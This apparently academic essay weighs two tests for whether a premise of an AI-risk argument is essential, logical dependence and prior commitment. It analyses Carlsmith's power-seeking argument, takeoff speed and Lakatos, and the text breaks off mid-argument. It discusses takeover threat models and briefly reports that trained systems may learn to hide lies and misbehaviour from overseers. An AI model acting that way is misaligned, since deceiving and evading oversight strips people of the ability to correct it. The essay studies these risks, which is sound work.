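# Logical dependence and prior commitment as tests of whether an AI risk premise is essential

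## What it means for a premise to be essential

The conclusion of an AI risk argument is that advanced AI could, or probably will, kill or permanently disempower humanity. Its premises usually concern how quickly AI will improve, what goals AI systems will have and what people will be able to do about them. Many of these premises are forecasts, and new evidence sometimes makes one look doubtful or false. The practical question is then whether the argument fails too.

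A premise is essential to an argument if the argument fails when the premise is false. People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether a premise is essential. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier treats a very rapid rise in AI ability as central to the book's argument. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments do not depend on one.

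### Premises and support

Here is a short AI risk argument, made up for illustration:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are better at AI research than people are.
2. Once they do, AI will rise from below human ability to far above it within weeks.
3. If the rise takes only weeks, developers will run out of time, and dangerous mistakes will remain in the systems' goals.
4. If AI systems far more able than people have dangerous mistakes in their goals, those systems will permanently take power from humanity.

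Conclusion: AI will permanently disempower humanity.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. This one is valid because each step supplies the condition that the next step needs. Without premise 2, it is no longer valid, because nothing connects better AI research with a shortage of time. The conclusion might still be true, since developers might leave dangerous mistakes in place even if they had twenty years to look for them. Anyone who believes that can use it as a substitute premise, one that replaces premise 2 and restores support for the conclusion. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether the result is the old argument or a new one.

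Few authors claim that their conclusion is certain, so validity is only half of the matter. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues in six steps that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on plans of their own; that there will be strong incentives to build them; that it will be much harder to build ones with safe goals than ones that merely look attractive to deploy; that some of the unsafe ones will seek power over humans; that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity; and that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. He gives each premise a rough probability and arrives at about 5% overall. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises hold, so the total is their product:

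P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

If each of the six factors were 60% (these are not Carlsmith's figures), the product would be about 4.7%, and evidence that halved any one factor would halve the product. Evidence against a premise can therefore weaken the conclusion without showing that the premise is false.

How much a premise's failure matters also depends on how strong the conclusion is. Suppose someone thinks that a rise within weeks is 80% likely, that disempowerment is 70% likely if it happens, and that disempowerment is 10% likely if it does not. Their overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 58%. If evidence then rules out the rapid rise, the estimate drops to 10%, which still gives some support to the claim that AI *could* disempower humanity but not to the claim that it *probably will*.

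### Fast takeoff, intelligence explosion and discontinuity

Many disputes over AI risk premises concern the way AI will progress, and they often run together claims that can come apart.

A fast takeoff is a rapid rise of AI from below human ability to far above it. Authors disagree about how rapid it must be. According to an online catalogue, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to vastly beyond it: minutes, hours or days is fast, months or years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. A rise that took eighteen months would be moderate on Bostrom's scale and could well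 be fast on Christiano's.

An intelligence explosion, informally "FOOM", is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems at a growing rate. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that modellers commonly use:

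dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly current capability contributes to further improvement. Growth is slower than exponential if r is below 1 and exponential if r equals 1. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date in the equation. Ord adds that in some other equations, A grows faster than any exponential but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date.

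Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They call the weaker condition "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their models Good's "unquestionably" does not hold, because new ideas may become harder to find or a shortage of some input may limit the feedback loop. They tentatively estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive, and they put the recent figure at about 9% and increasing.

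The catalogue quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who says a discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some measure of progress well above what people would have expected from past progress. She measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain.

Any of these can occur without the others. If r = 2 in the equation above, the feedback loop is explosive whatever the value of k. But if A = 1 stands for human level and A = 100 for far above it, the rise from one to the other takes about fifty years when k is 0.02 a year and about a week when k is 50 a year. Only the second case is a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. A fast takeoff might also happen without a feedback loop, for instance if a new method suddenly made far better use of existing computers. A discontinuity can be modest. For example, a program could put machine translation ten years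 ahead of its trend and leave AI well below people at most other work. And a very fast rise need not be a discontinuity if the trend was already accelerating and someone extrapolated it correctly.

These differences affect what the evidence shows. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a critique of existential-risk claims, describes the intelligence explosion as their "foundational premise" and contrasts the rapid but largely continuous progress of recent years with predictions of a sharp, discontinuous leap. Continuous progress is good evidence that no large discontinuity has happened so far, but much weaker evidence about feedback, since a feedback loop can strengthen while progress remains smooth. The paper also observes that no AI design has shown sustained and autonomous self-improvement, which bears more directly on the intelligence explosion.

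### Hard core and protective belt

Philosophers of science have a vocabulary from Imre Lakatos for deciding what a failed prediction defeats. Lakatos held that scientists work within research programmes, long series of theories that share some central claims. Supporters of a programme protect these claims, its hard core, from refutation, but may revise the auxiliary claims that form its protective belt. In Newton's programme the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, astronomers cannot predict what anyone will see in the night sky from those laws alone; they must add the positions, masses and velocities of particular bodies. If the prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of the laws or added claims is false. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*,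 imagines a planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian suggests that a small unseen planet is pulling on it. When telescopes find nothing, he suggests that a cloud of dust hides the small planet. When a satellite finds no cloud, he questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments, still without questioning Newton's laws.

Whether giving up a claim repairs an argument or abandons it depends on whether the claim belongs to the protective belt or the hard core. An astronomer who gives up the hidden planet has repaired the Newtonian account of that orbit, but one who gives up the law of gravitation has abandoned the Newtonian programme. Similarly, if fast takeoff belongs to the protective belt of an AI risk argument, a defender who drops it and argues from a slower rise has repaired the argument. If it belongs to the hard core, the evidence has refuted the argument and the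 defender is now offering a different one. Logic alone does not determine which claims are in the core, since in Lakatos's longer essay, in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, the core is "irrefutable" by its supporters' own decision. Lakatos did not consider every repair respectable, because he wanted a programme's revisions to predict new facts and at least some of those predictions to come true.

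### The two tests

Defenders and critics of AI risk arguments sort premises by two different tests.

**Logical-dependence test.** A premise is essential if, without it, the conclusion no longer follows or loses its stated degree of support.

**Prior-commitment test.** A premise is essential if, before the contrary evidence appeared, proponents treated it as one the conclusion stood or fell with.

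The logical-dependence test requires the premises and the conclusion, regardless of who wrote them down or when. The prior-commitment test requires dated texts in which the proponents treated the premise as essential, rather than just mentioning it in passing. In the table, "declared" means that the proponents treated the premise this way.

| Premise | Logical dependence | Prior commitment | Illustrative example (invented) |
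|---|---|---|---|
| Required and declared | Essential | Essential | An author argues only from a fast takeoff and writes that without one there is no danger. |
| Required but never stated | Essential | Not essential | An author moves from "AI will have bad goals" to "AI will take over" and never mentions that people must be unable to switch it off. |
| Declared but not required | Not essential | Essential | An author writes that the case collapses without a fast takeoff, though its other premises would support the same conclusion over decades. |
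| Neither | Not essential | Not essential | An author remarks that the first dangerous system will probably come from a government laboratory, and nothing follows from it. |

The tests give different results only in the two middle rows. A defender may say that the argument never needed the premise, and a critic may answer that the premise was central when proponents first made the argument. Both may be right, because proponents can declare a premise that their argument does not require. In that case, the defender and the critic disagree about which of these facts should determine whether the premise is essential.

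Arguments often depend on unstated premises, including the arguments of sceptics. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the reasoning of prominent commentators and marks each premise as explicit or implicit. One of them is the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses existential risk from AI. The paper marks his premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof as explicit, and his premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim as implicit. Without the implicit premise, the rule about proof would not apply to AI risk.

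*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) offers a contested case. Thorstad argues that writers on AI risk need much more than their common observation that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he has other values. In his view, the argument requires the stronger premise that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's fourth premise, however, is only that *some* unsafe systems will seek power, and his six-step argument is valid without any claim about a wide range of agents. Thorstad's stronger premise is part of the usual defence of that fourth premise. It may therefore be required for one argument and unnecessary for another, even within the same report.

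### Essential to what?

The simplest thing to test is a single argument as one text stated it at one time. Premise 2 of the example above is essential to that argument, and later papers cannot change that.

A premise can be essential to an argument without being essential to its conclusion, because other arguments may support the same conclusion. None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions a fast takeoff or an intelligence explosion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) contains a shorter argument that also omits them: AI agents will tend to seek power, developers will find it hard to remove this tendency reliably before release, and superhuman agents that seek power could do catastrophic harm. Someone who finds either argument persuasive can give up fast takeoff and still have a reason to believe that AI could disempower humanity. Evidence that capable AI systems do not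 seek power would be far more damaging, since it would weaken both arguments. *Humanity in the Age of AI* calls the intelligence explosion the foundational premise of the existential-risk thesis, but that description is inaccurate for these arguments, though it may fit older ones. However, an argument that gives the conclusion a 5% probability cannot replace one that was supposed to make it nearly certain.

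A premise may also be essential to a group's whole body of work, including its research priorities and policies. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and Collier traces this to specific beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single AI able to improve its own code. If those beliefs were false, Yudkowsky and Soares could still warn that AI might disempower humanity, but they would need new grounds for the limit of eight. Whether a premise is essential also depends on whose work is in question. Collier notes that many researchers who fear an AI takeover are much less convinced that an uncontrollable intelligence explosion is coming, so a critic who proves that Yudkowsky's writings depend on one has not yet addressed those researchers' arguments.

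## The case for judging by logical dependence

Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on when or why someone wrote the argument. Suppose two people draw the same conclusion from the same premises. One wrote in 2008, long before anyone could test the premises. The other wrote last week, after evidence had refuted something she used to believe, and she badly wants to keep her conclusion. The conclusion follows in both texts or in neither, because validity is a relation between premises and a conclusion.

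Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A critic might show that a defender stopped mentioning fast takeoff only when the evidence turned against it. The critic would then have learned something about the defender, but would not have found a false premise or a faulty step in the defender's current argument.

Judging by history can also mean treating the same argument differently depending on who makes it. If someone who had never heard of fast takeoff proposed Carlsmith's six premises tomorrow, critics would have to answer them. It would be strange if they could dismiss the same premises from an older author because that author once believed in fast takeoff. A government deciding whether to restrict AI development needs to know whether AI is dangerous, and the best argument available today bears on that even if an earlier one failed.

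Philosophers of science have a related disagreement about whether a theory gains more support from predicting an unknown fact than from explaining a known one. Psillos (1999), in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, imagines a theorist who predicts a phenomenon without knowing that an experimenter has already found it. If only unknown facts could support a theory, this prediction would stop supporting it as soon as the theorist heard about the experiment, which Psillos thinks can't be right. He cares mainly about whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory, although he gives some extra weight to predictions of unknown facts because they carry a greater risk of refutation. His view therefore only partly supports the logical-dependence side, because he gives little weight to when a fact was discovered but still considers how someone built the theory.

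The origin of a claim also matters when readers take the claim on trust. Carlsmith's probabilities are his own judgements, and he warns that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected for being concerned" about it. This selection is a reason to be cautious about his numbers, but it doesn't affect whether his conclusion follows from his premises.

### A formal definition

To apply the logical-dependence test, one needs a conclusion C, a premise P and a premise pool, which is the full set of premises that a defender may draw on. The definition is then:

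**P is essential to C, relative to a pool, if the pool supports C and the pool without P does not.**

Equivalently, P is essential if it belongs to every minimal premise set for C in the pool. A minimal premise set supports C but stops doing so if any member is removed. To see why the definitions agree, suppose the pool still supports C without P. We can then discard premises one at a time until every remaining one is needed, which leaves a minimal premise set without P. Conversely, if some minimal premise set doesn't contain P, C still follows from that set after P is deleted from the pool.

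The last step assumes that adding premises to a set never destroys its support for C. This holds for valid arguments, but it can fail when the premises only make C probable. Consider this pool:

- A company has released an AI system with dangerous goals.
- The company has an off switch for the system.
- The off switch does not work.

Let C be "the system will do serious damage". The dangerous release makes C likely, the off switch makes it unlikely, and the fault in the switch makes it likely again. Without the premise about the fault, the pool no longer supports C, so that premise is essential by the definition in bold. Yet the dangerous release on its own is a minimal premise set, and it doesn't include the fault. The definition in bold is better for probable conclusions, because a risk estimate should take the off switch into account.

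A pool may also contain the same claim twice. If it includes both "takeoff will be fast" and "takeoff will be fast and one company will lead it", deleting only the shorter premise doesn't remove the claim, because the longer one entails it. Evidence against a fast takeoff counts against both. Testing whether a premise P is essential must therefore involve deleting P and every premise that entails it.

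### Two routes to one conclusion

Let C be the claim that we get only one try at aligning a dangerous AI. Aligning an AI means giving it goals that are safe for people. If C is true and that try fails, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Here are two ways to argue for C.

Route one, the speed route:

- Takeoff will be fast.
- If takeoff is fast, we get only one try.

Route two, the containment route:

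- Some misaligned AI system will be beyond containment.
- If some misaligned AI system is beyond containment, we get only one try.

The conditional in the speed route is plausible because, in a fast takeoff, AI could go from too weak to do much harm to too strong to correct before anyone had learned from a failure. The conditional in the containment route doesn't depend on speed. If nobody can confine a system or shut it down, people can't replace its goals with better ones, even if it took thirty years to build.

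Whether fast takeoff is essential to C depends on the pool:

| Premise pool | Minimal premise sets for C | Is fast takeoff essential to C? |
|---|---|---|
| The speed route only | The two speed premises | Yes |
| Both routes | The two speed premises; the two containment premises | No |
| Both routes, without "some misaligned AI system will be beyond containment" | The two speed premises | Yes |

Fast takeoff is always essential to the speed route, because the route's other premises don't lead to C without it. When both routes are in the pool, however, neither fast takeoff nor any other single premise is essential to C, because a defender can lose any one of the four and still have a complete route. But a defender who loses one premise from each route has no argument for C.

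This makes clear that defenders who say they never needed a fast takeoff are now relying on the containment route, or on some third one, and must defend every premise in it. The definition can't settle the dispute between Collier and Yudkowsky until someone specifies what is in the pool.

### Carlsmith's argument without a fast takeoff

Carlsmith's argument is good to test because he gives each premise its own probability. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people.

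| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability in 2021, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
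| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

None of Carlsmith's six premises is about takeoff speed. He distinguishes five ideas that people often associate with existential risk from AI: a fast takeoff, a discontinuity, an intelligence explosion, a concentrated takeoff (which leaves one group or AI system far ahead of all others), and recursive self-improvement (in which a single system repeatedly improves itself). He assumes none of them. In a footnote, he acknowledges that some people treat claims about takeoff as essential to the basic argument,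 and says that he does not. Removing all five ideas leaves the six premises intact, and the conclusion still follows from them.

He also explains why he thinks a slow takeoff could end badly. When AI improves gradually, weaker systems will probably misbehave first, and people will have time to notice. Carlsmith calls these incidents warning shots, and he doubts they would be enough. Developers might notice a problem without being able to solve it, or might fix only its visible signs. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so warning shots may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. And some companies or governments may continue despite the warnings. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, which is still getting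 worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

He also doesn't think that one AI system has to take over the world for people to be disempowered. No single human rules over the chimpanzees, he points out, but they are still disempowered. Many AI systems of similar ability could leave people in the same position.

Still, speed affects Carlsmith's numbers. A rapid rise would leave less time to learn from failures, and a lead of a few months over competitors would be worth more. In discussing his 40% for permanent disempowerment, he says that a trillion dollars of damage would not necessarily grow into the loss of all human power, "especially in slower take-off scenarios". Suppose, with invented figures, that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely once the first four premises hold, and that the chance of disempowerment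 is 60% after a fast one and 20% after a slow one. The average is 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figure. If evidence then rules out a fast takeoff, the 40% becomes 20% and the total falls from about 5.1% to about 2.6%.

On these figures, a fast takeoff is not essential to the claim that AI could disempower humanity. But it is essential to the claim that the risk is about 5%, since without it the conclusion loses half its stated support. A defender who says that Carlsmith's argument doesn't need a fast takeoff is therefore right about its logical structure, but may be overestimating how strong the argument is without one.

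If Carlsmith's six premises are the only ones available, each is essential to his conclusion, because no other premise can replace it. The last is essential only because he argues for an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An AI risk argument can stop at disempowerment, for which the first five premises are enough. Their probabilities multiply to about 5.4%.

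In a wider pool, even the first five are not strictly essential. Carlsmith describes his total as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For instance, people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release them by accident. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. But he also says he would be much less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false.

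To remove the premise about strong incentives, one has to ask how likely the catastrophe would be without relying on such incentives. This means estimating the later factors again, since Carlsmith's figures for them assume that the incentives exist. Crossing out the premise's 80% would instead treat the premise as certain and raise the total to about 6.4%.

Which premises appear in an argument also depends on how the author divides it up. In an appendix, Carlsmith offers a version with three premises: building the systems becomes possible (65%), making safe ones is much harder than making attractive but unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower people on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%. Strong incentives are no longer a premise, but they still affect the result, because Carlsmith lowers the estimate for the difficulty of safe design from 40% to 35% to reflect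 that this version doesn't assume them. A critic who looked only at the three-premise version might conclude that incentives had never mattered.

Both critics and defenders can use the logical-dependence test. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences establishes the strong premise about power-seeking that he thinks the argument needs. If he is right, the argument fails no matter who makes it, so he does not need to show what anyone believed in the past.

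### Which parts of a theory earn its success

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question for decades. Scientific realists believe that very successful theories are at least approximately true, because otherwise their success would be a miracle. Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories that were successful in their day but turned out to be false. It included the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, and theories in which light travels through a medium called the ether.

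Psillos answers that some parts of a theory contribute to its successes and others are idle. Newton claimed that the centre of mass of the universe is at absolute rest, but this contributed nothing to his successful predictions. A realist can give up the idle parts and go on believing the rest. To tell them apart, Psillos needs a criterion for when a hypothesis is essential. Suppose that a hypothesis H, together with some other hypotheses and background assumptions, entails a prediction. H is essential to the prediction if:

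1. the other hypotheses and assumptions do not yield the prediction on their own; and
2. no other available hypothesis that is consistent with them can replace H without loss.

In an AI risk argument, the conclusion takes the place of the prediction. Fast takeoff meets the first condition in the speed route. Whether it meets the second depends on whether the containment premises count as an available replacement.

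If any replacement were allowed, no hypothesis would be essential, because anyone can invent an alternative that includes the prediction. Psillos therefore requires a replacement to be independently motivated, potentially explanatory and not ad hoc (made up just to get the result).

Lyons (2006) criticised this criterion in detail in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera* and returned to it in *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate* (2009). He complains that Psillos never says when a rival hypothesis counts as available or what makes it potentially explanatory. He also thinks some of the limits are too strict. Einstein's theory contradicts assumptions that came with Newton's, such as the assumption that mass and distance are constant, so it would not qualify as a replacement for any part of Newton's theory. But Lyons argues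 that the criterion is useless without the limits, because some other hypothesis will always yield the same prediction.

His example of Einstein has a parallel in AI. Someone who gives up fast takeoff may also give up the idea of a single dominant AI and argue instead from the premise that many systems gain influence over decades. These new premises are inconsistent with much of the older argument. Rejecting them for that reason would be unreasonable, but it would also be hard to say that only one premise had changed.

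Lyons would drop the requirement that a hypothesis be essential and instead credit the hypotheses that scientists *actually used* to reach a prediction, which historians can find in the original texts. Some of these were false. Kepler, for example, reasoned from the idea that something coming from the sun pushes the planets along, and Lyons concludes that cases like this count against realism. *The historical challenge to realism and essential deployment* defends the requirement by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one shouldn't assume more than necessary. If a scientist used a strong hypothesis where a weaker one would have done, success supports only the weaker one. The same reasoning favours the logical-dependence test. An author may have assumed fast takeoff when a weaker premise would have supported the same conclusion, in which case evidence against fast takeoff weakens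 the case for that conclusion only to a limited extent.

Peters (2014), in *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets*, agrees with Lyons and Vickers that "available" is vague, and shows that on one natural reading no theoretical claim would be essential. On that reading, any weaker claim that H entails is an available replacement for H. Augustin Fresnel assumed an ether in the nineteenth century because he thought light waves needed something to travel through. One could drop the ether and simply assume the waves. But one could then drop the waves too and assume some consequence of them, and so on, until only the observations that the theory was supposed to predict were left.

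According to Peters, Vickers replies by first separating the claims that entail a result from those that merely influenced the scientist. Each claim that entails the result can then be reduced to the weakest part that still lets the result follow. To stop this process from going too far, Vickers looks for the points in the derivation where two or more claims combine to yield something new. He allows those claims to be weakened, but not to be replaced with what they jointly yield.

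Take the earlier example of developers who run out of time to remove dangerous mistakes from AI systems' goals. Two premises combine there:

- The rise will take only weeks.
- If the rise takes only weeks, dangerous mistakes will remain.

Without Vickers's rule, a defender could delete both premises and assume that dangerous mistakes will remain. With the rule, two premises have to stay. But the first can still become very weak. The weakest claim that will do, given the second premise, is this:

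- Either the rise will take only weeks or dangerous mistakes will remain anyway.

If the rise takes weeks, the second premise implies that mistakes will remain, and if it doesn't, the new claim implies the same, so the structure that Vickers wants to preserve is intact. But once evidence has ruled out a rise within weeks, the new claim can be true only if dangerous mistakes remain, which is what the defender was trying to show. The rule therefore prevents an obvious shortcut but doesn't guarantee that the remaining premises are informative.

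Peters also argues that results rarely follow from a theory without extra assumptions, so whether a claim entails a result or merely influenced someone depends on which assumptions are included. He adds that a result can be derived in many different ways, and the derivation a scientist found may be a matter of chance. His main objection is that Vickers considers one derivation at a time. A physicist needs only the mechanical properties of atoms to predict the random jiggling of small particles in a liquid, and a chemist needs only their chemical properties to predict the proportions in which elements combine. Neither prediction requires the claim that the *same* atoms have both sets of properties, but that claim explains why atomic theory succeeds in so many different areas.

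Peters would instead keep the claims that unify a theory, meaning those that yield more confirmed results than were used to construct them. Peters would therefore keep the idea that light is a transverse wave, since it accounts for several different laws of optics, but drop the ether, which adds no confirmed results of its own.

Something like this may be true of fast takeoff. An author might use it to argue that we get only one try, that a single AI system will dominate, that there will be no useful warnings and that governments must act before the danger is visible. Each conclusion might have another argument behind it, in which case fast takeoff would not be essential to any of them. But if fast takeoff were rejected, the author would need four new arguments and might have no reason to expect all four conclusions to be true together. Testing the conclusions one by one would not reveal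 this. The comparison is limited, though, because Peters counts observations that scientists have confirmed, and nobody has confirmed any of these four conclusions.

*Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI* (Vickers 2017) reduces what a realist must show to answer the pessimistic meta-induction (PMI), the argument from past failures. When a theory turns out to be partly false, the realist need only show that the false parts did not deserve belief, not which other parts did. Defenders of AI risk arguments have a similar advantage. They can show that fast takeoff is not essential to a conclusion by giving one good argument that does without it, while a critic who says it is essential has to rule out every such argument in the pool. Kyle Stanford objects that realists make these selections with the benefit of hindsight, and critics of AI risk arguments suspect defenders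 of doing the same.

### How far a defender can retreat

The problem of elimination is more serious for AI risk arguments than for scientific theories. In the scientific cases, everyone already accepts the result. Someone who assumes Fresnel's observations in place of his theory gives up an explanation but says nothing controversial. In an AI risk argument, the conclusion is in dispute, so a defender who keeps weakening a premise may end up assuming what the argument was supposed to prove.

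Here is how such a retreat might go, in an invented example where the conclusion is that AI will permanently disempower humanity:

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will rise from below human ability to far above it within weeks | AI passes through the human range over several years |
| AI will improve faster than developers can find dangerous mistakes in its goals | Developers reliably find the mistakes in each new generation of systems before releasing it |
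| Some AI system with dangerous goals will be beyond human control | Very little, short of a long period in which people safely control systems far more able than themselves |
| Some AI system will permanently take power from humanity | Nothing that is not already evidence against the conclusion |

Moving from the first row to the second may well be an improvement, because the argument always depended on whether developers would have enough time, not on the exact number of weeks. The second premise is directly about that, and people can investigate it. The premise in the third row is much harder to test, though there could still be good reasons to believe it. In the last row, the defender has just restated the conclusion.

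Weakening premises in this way can help only up to a point. If a premise or a set of premises entails a conclusion, the conclusion is true whenever they all are, so they can't be more probable together than the conclusion is. A defender who weakens the premises but keeps the entailment can raise their joint probability only up to that limit. Someone who gives the conclusion a 5% chance must give the weakened premises, taken together, at most 5%. The weakened premises are easier to defend against any particular piece of evidence, but they give a doubter no new reason to accept the conclusion.

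Following Psillos's limits on replacements, a substitute premise should count as a candidate only if there is some reason to believe it besides the fact that the conclusion needs it. Carlsmith's premise that some deployed systems will do enormous damage meets this standard. He argues for it from the number of organisations that will be able to build such systems, the differences in how careful they will be, and the pressure on each to keep up with its competitors. None of these grounds depends on a fast takeoff, and a reader can dispute any of them without first deciding whether AI will disempower humanity.

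Carlsmith also shows the appeal of a broader concern. He begins with the thought that building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he compares the project to building a second advanced species that people don't yet understand and may not be able to control. Evidence about takeoff speed could hardly refute this concern, but it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is and how it would happen. Carlsmith describes the related argument from humanity's power over chimpanzees as "suggestive, but far from airtight", noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. He gives the six premises to make a more specific argument. He also warns that compressing an argument into very few premises can hide how many separate things have to be true.

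So defenders who say that an argument never needed a fast takeoff should list the remaining premises and give reasons for each. In the two-route example, they would have to give reasons to think that some misaligned system will be impossible to contain, and those reasons could not include how quickly it arrived.

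## The case for judging by prior commitment

Suppose an author gives up the premise of fast takeoff in response to evidence, then lists her remaining premises and gives reasons for each. Critics should answer this revised argument, and supporters of the prior-commitment test can agree. But those supporters object if she also claims that the evidence refuted nothing because her argument never needed fast takeoff. If she can decide after the evidence comes in which premises mattered, she can always decide that the refuted ones didn't. No evidence could then count against her, and readers could never tell which premises she had committed herself to.

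Probability theory makes this complaint more exact. In the earlier example, where someone's estimate of disempowerment was 58%, proof of a rise within weeks would move her estimate up to 70%, and proof against one would move it down to 10%. Her estimate can't rise in one case without falling in the other, because 58% is the average of the two figures, weighted by how likely she thought each case was. If she still says 58% after proof against a rise, then to be consistent she must hold that proof of one would also have left her estimate at 58%. That view is possible, but readers have reason to doubt that she held it all along if she spent ten years citing every sign of rapid progress as support for her conclusion. A dated text in which she gave both conditional estimates would settle the question.

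The prior-commitment test is for judging how the evidence affected the author's old argument. Using it isn't the genetic fallacy, since it doesn't involve rejecting her new argument because of its origin. The effect on the old argument matters to people who acted on it, such as a foundation that paid for research on sudden takeoffs, and to people deciding how far to trust her next forecast. Most readers can't check every premise themselves, so they rely more on her record, which doesn't help them if she can revise it whenever a forecast fails.

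### How Lakatos fixes a hard core

Lakatos seems at first to favour this test, since he thinks a programme's supporters decide what belongs to its hard core. Sometimes they do so in print at the start. His essay in Lakatos and Musgrave gives the example of Niels Bohr, who proposed five postulates about the atom in 1913. One was that an atom gives off energy only when it passes from one stable state to another. Lakatos treats the five postulates as the hard core of Bohr's programme, so a reader in 1913 could have known which revisions would end the programme.

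Lakatos also thinks that a theory's history matters when we judge it. He calls a series of theories scientific or pseudoscientific, never a single theory. If a theory is the latest in a series of retreats, each predicting less than the one before, that counts against it. This answers the earlier point that critics should treat Carlsmith's premises the same way whoever proposes them. On Lakatos's view, the same premises could deserve a better reception when a newcomer proposes them than when someone has retreated to them.

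His account of Newton suggests a way to tell a planned revision from an improvised one. Newton began with one point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like sun. He knew this model was false, because by his own third law the planet must pull on the sun too. He also knew roughly what would replace it: a sun and planet that both move round their common centre of gravity, then several planets, then balls instead of points, then forces between the planets. He made these early changes because his theory required them, and only later began to look anxiously at the observations. An AI author could defend herself in the same way if she wrote in 2010 that she was assuming a fast takeoff to keep her model simple and would relax the assumption later, but not if she first called it a simplification after evidence had appeared against it.

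Other remarks by Lakatos are less helpful to the test. In his account, scientists decide to protect the core from evidence, whereas the prior-commitment test looks for premises that proponents exposed to evidence. A supporter who vows never to give up a claim makes clear that it is central, but doesn't say what would refute it. Lakatos does say, however, that supporters may have to abandon the core if the programme stops predicting new facts.

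He also says that a core "develops slowly", through a long process of trial and error. An early text may therefore contain tentative claims, and a critic who holds its author to every claim in it may mistake these for settled commitments. According to Leslie Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, Lakatos even admitted that one can reconstruct a programme's core only with hindsight. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the idea of a hard core to rule out hindsight. However, the test does not need a complete core. A historian may need hindsight to see which claims survived all of a programme's revisions, but not to find a sentence in which an author says what her conclusion depends on.

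Finally, Lakatos didn't think commitment adds anything to a theory's value. In a 1973 lecture that opens *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978), he calls blind commitment "an intellectual crime" and says that a theory's scientific value is independent of the mind that creates it. He points out that Newton never believed that bodies attract each other at a distance. Lakatos gives weight to the order in which theories appeared but none to what their authors privately believed, so he could accept a prior-commitment test only if it relied on texts.

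### Stanford's argument against hindsight

Kyle Stanford spelled out his objection to the realists' use of hindsight in a 2006 book, which Peters quotes. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The realist has to show that the parts of an old theory that produced its success were true.
2. To find out which parts were true, he compares the old theory with today's theory.
3. To find out which parts produced the success, he uses today's theory again.
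4. The two lists will then match whether or not success has anything to do with truth, because he drew up both from the same source.
5. The match is therefore no evidence for realism.

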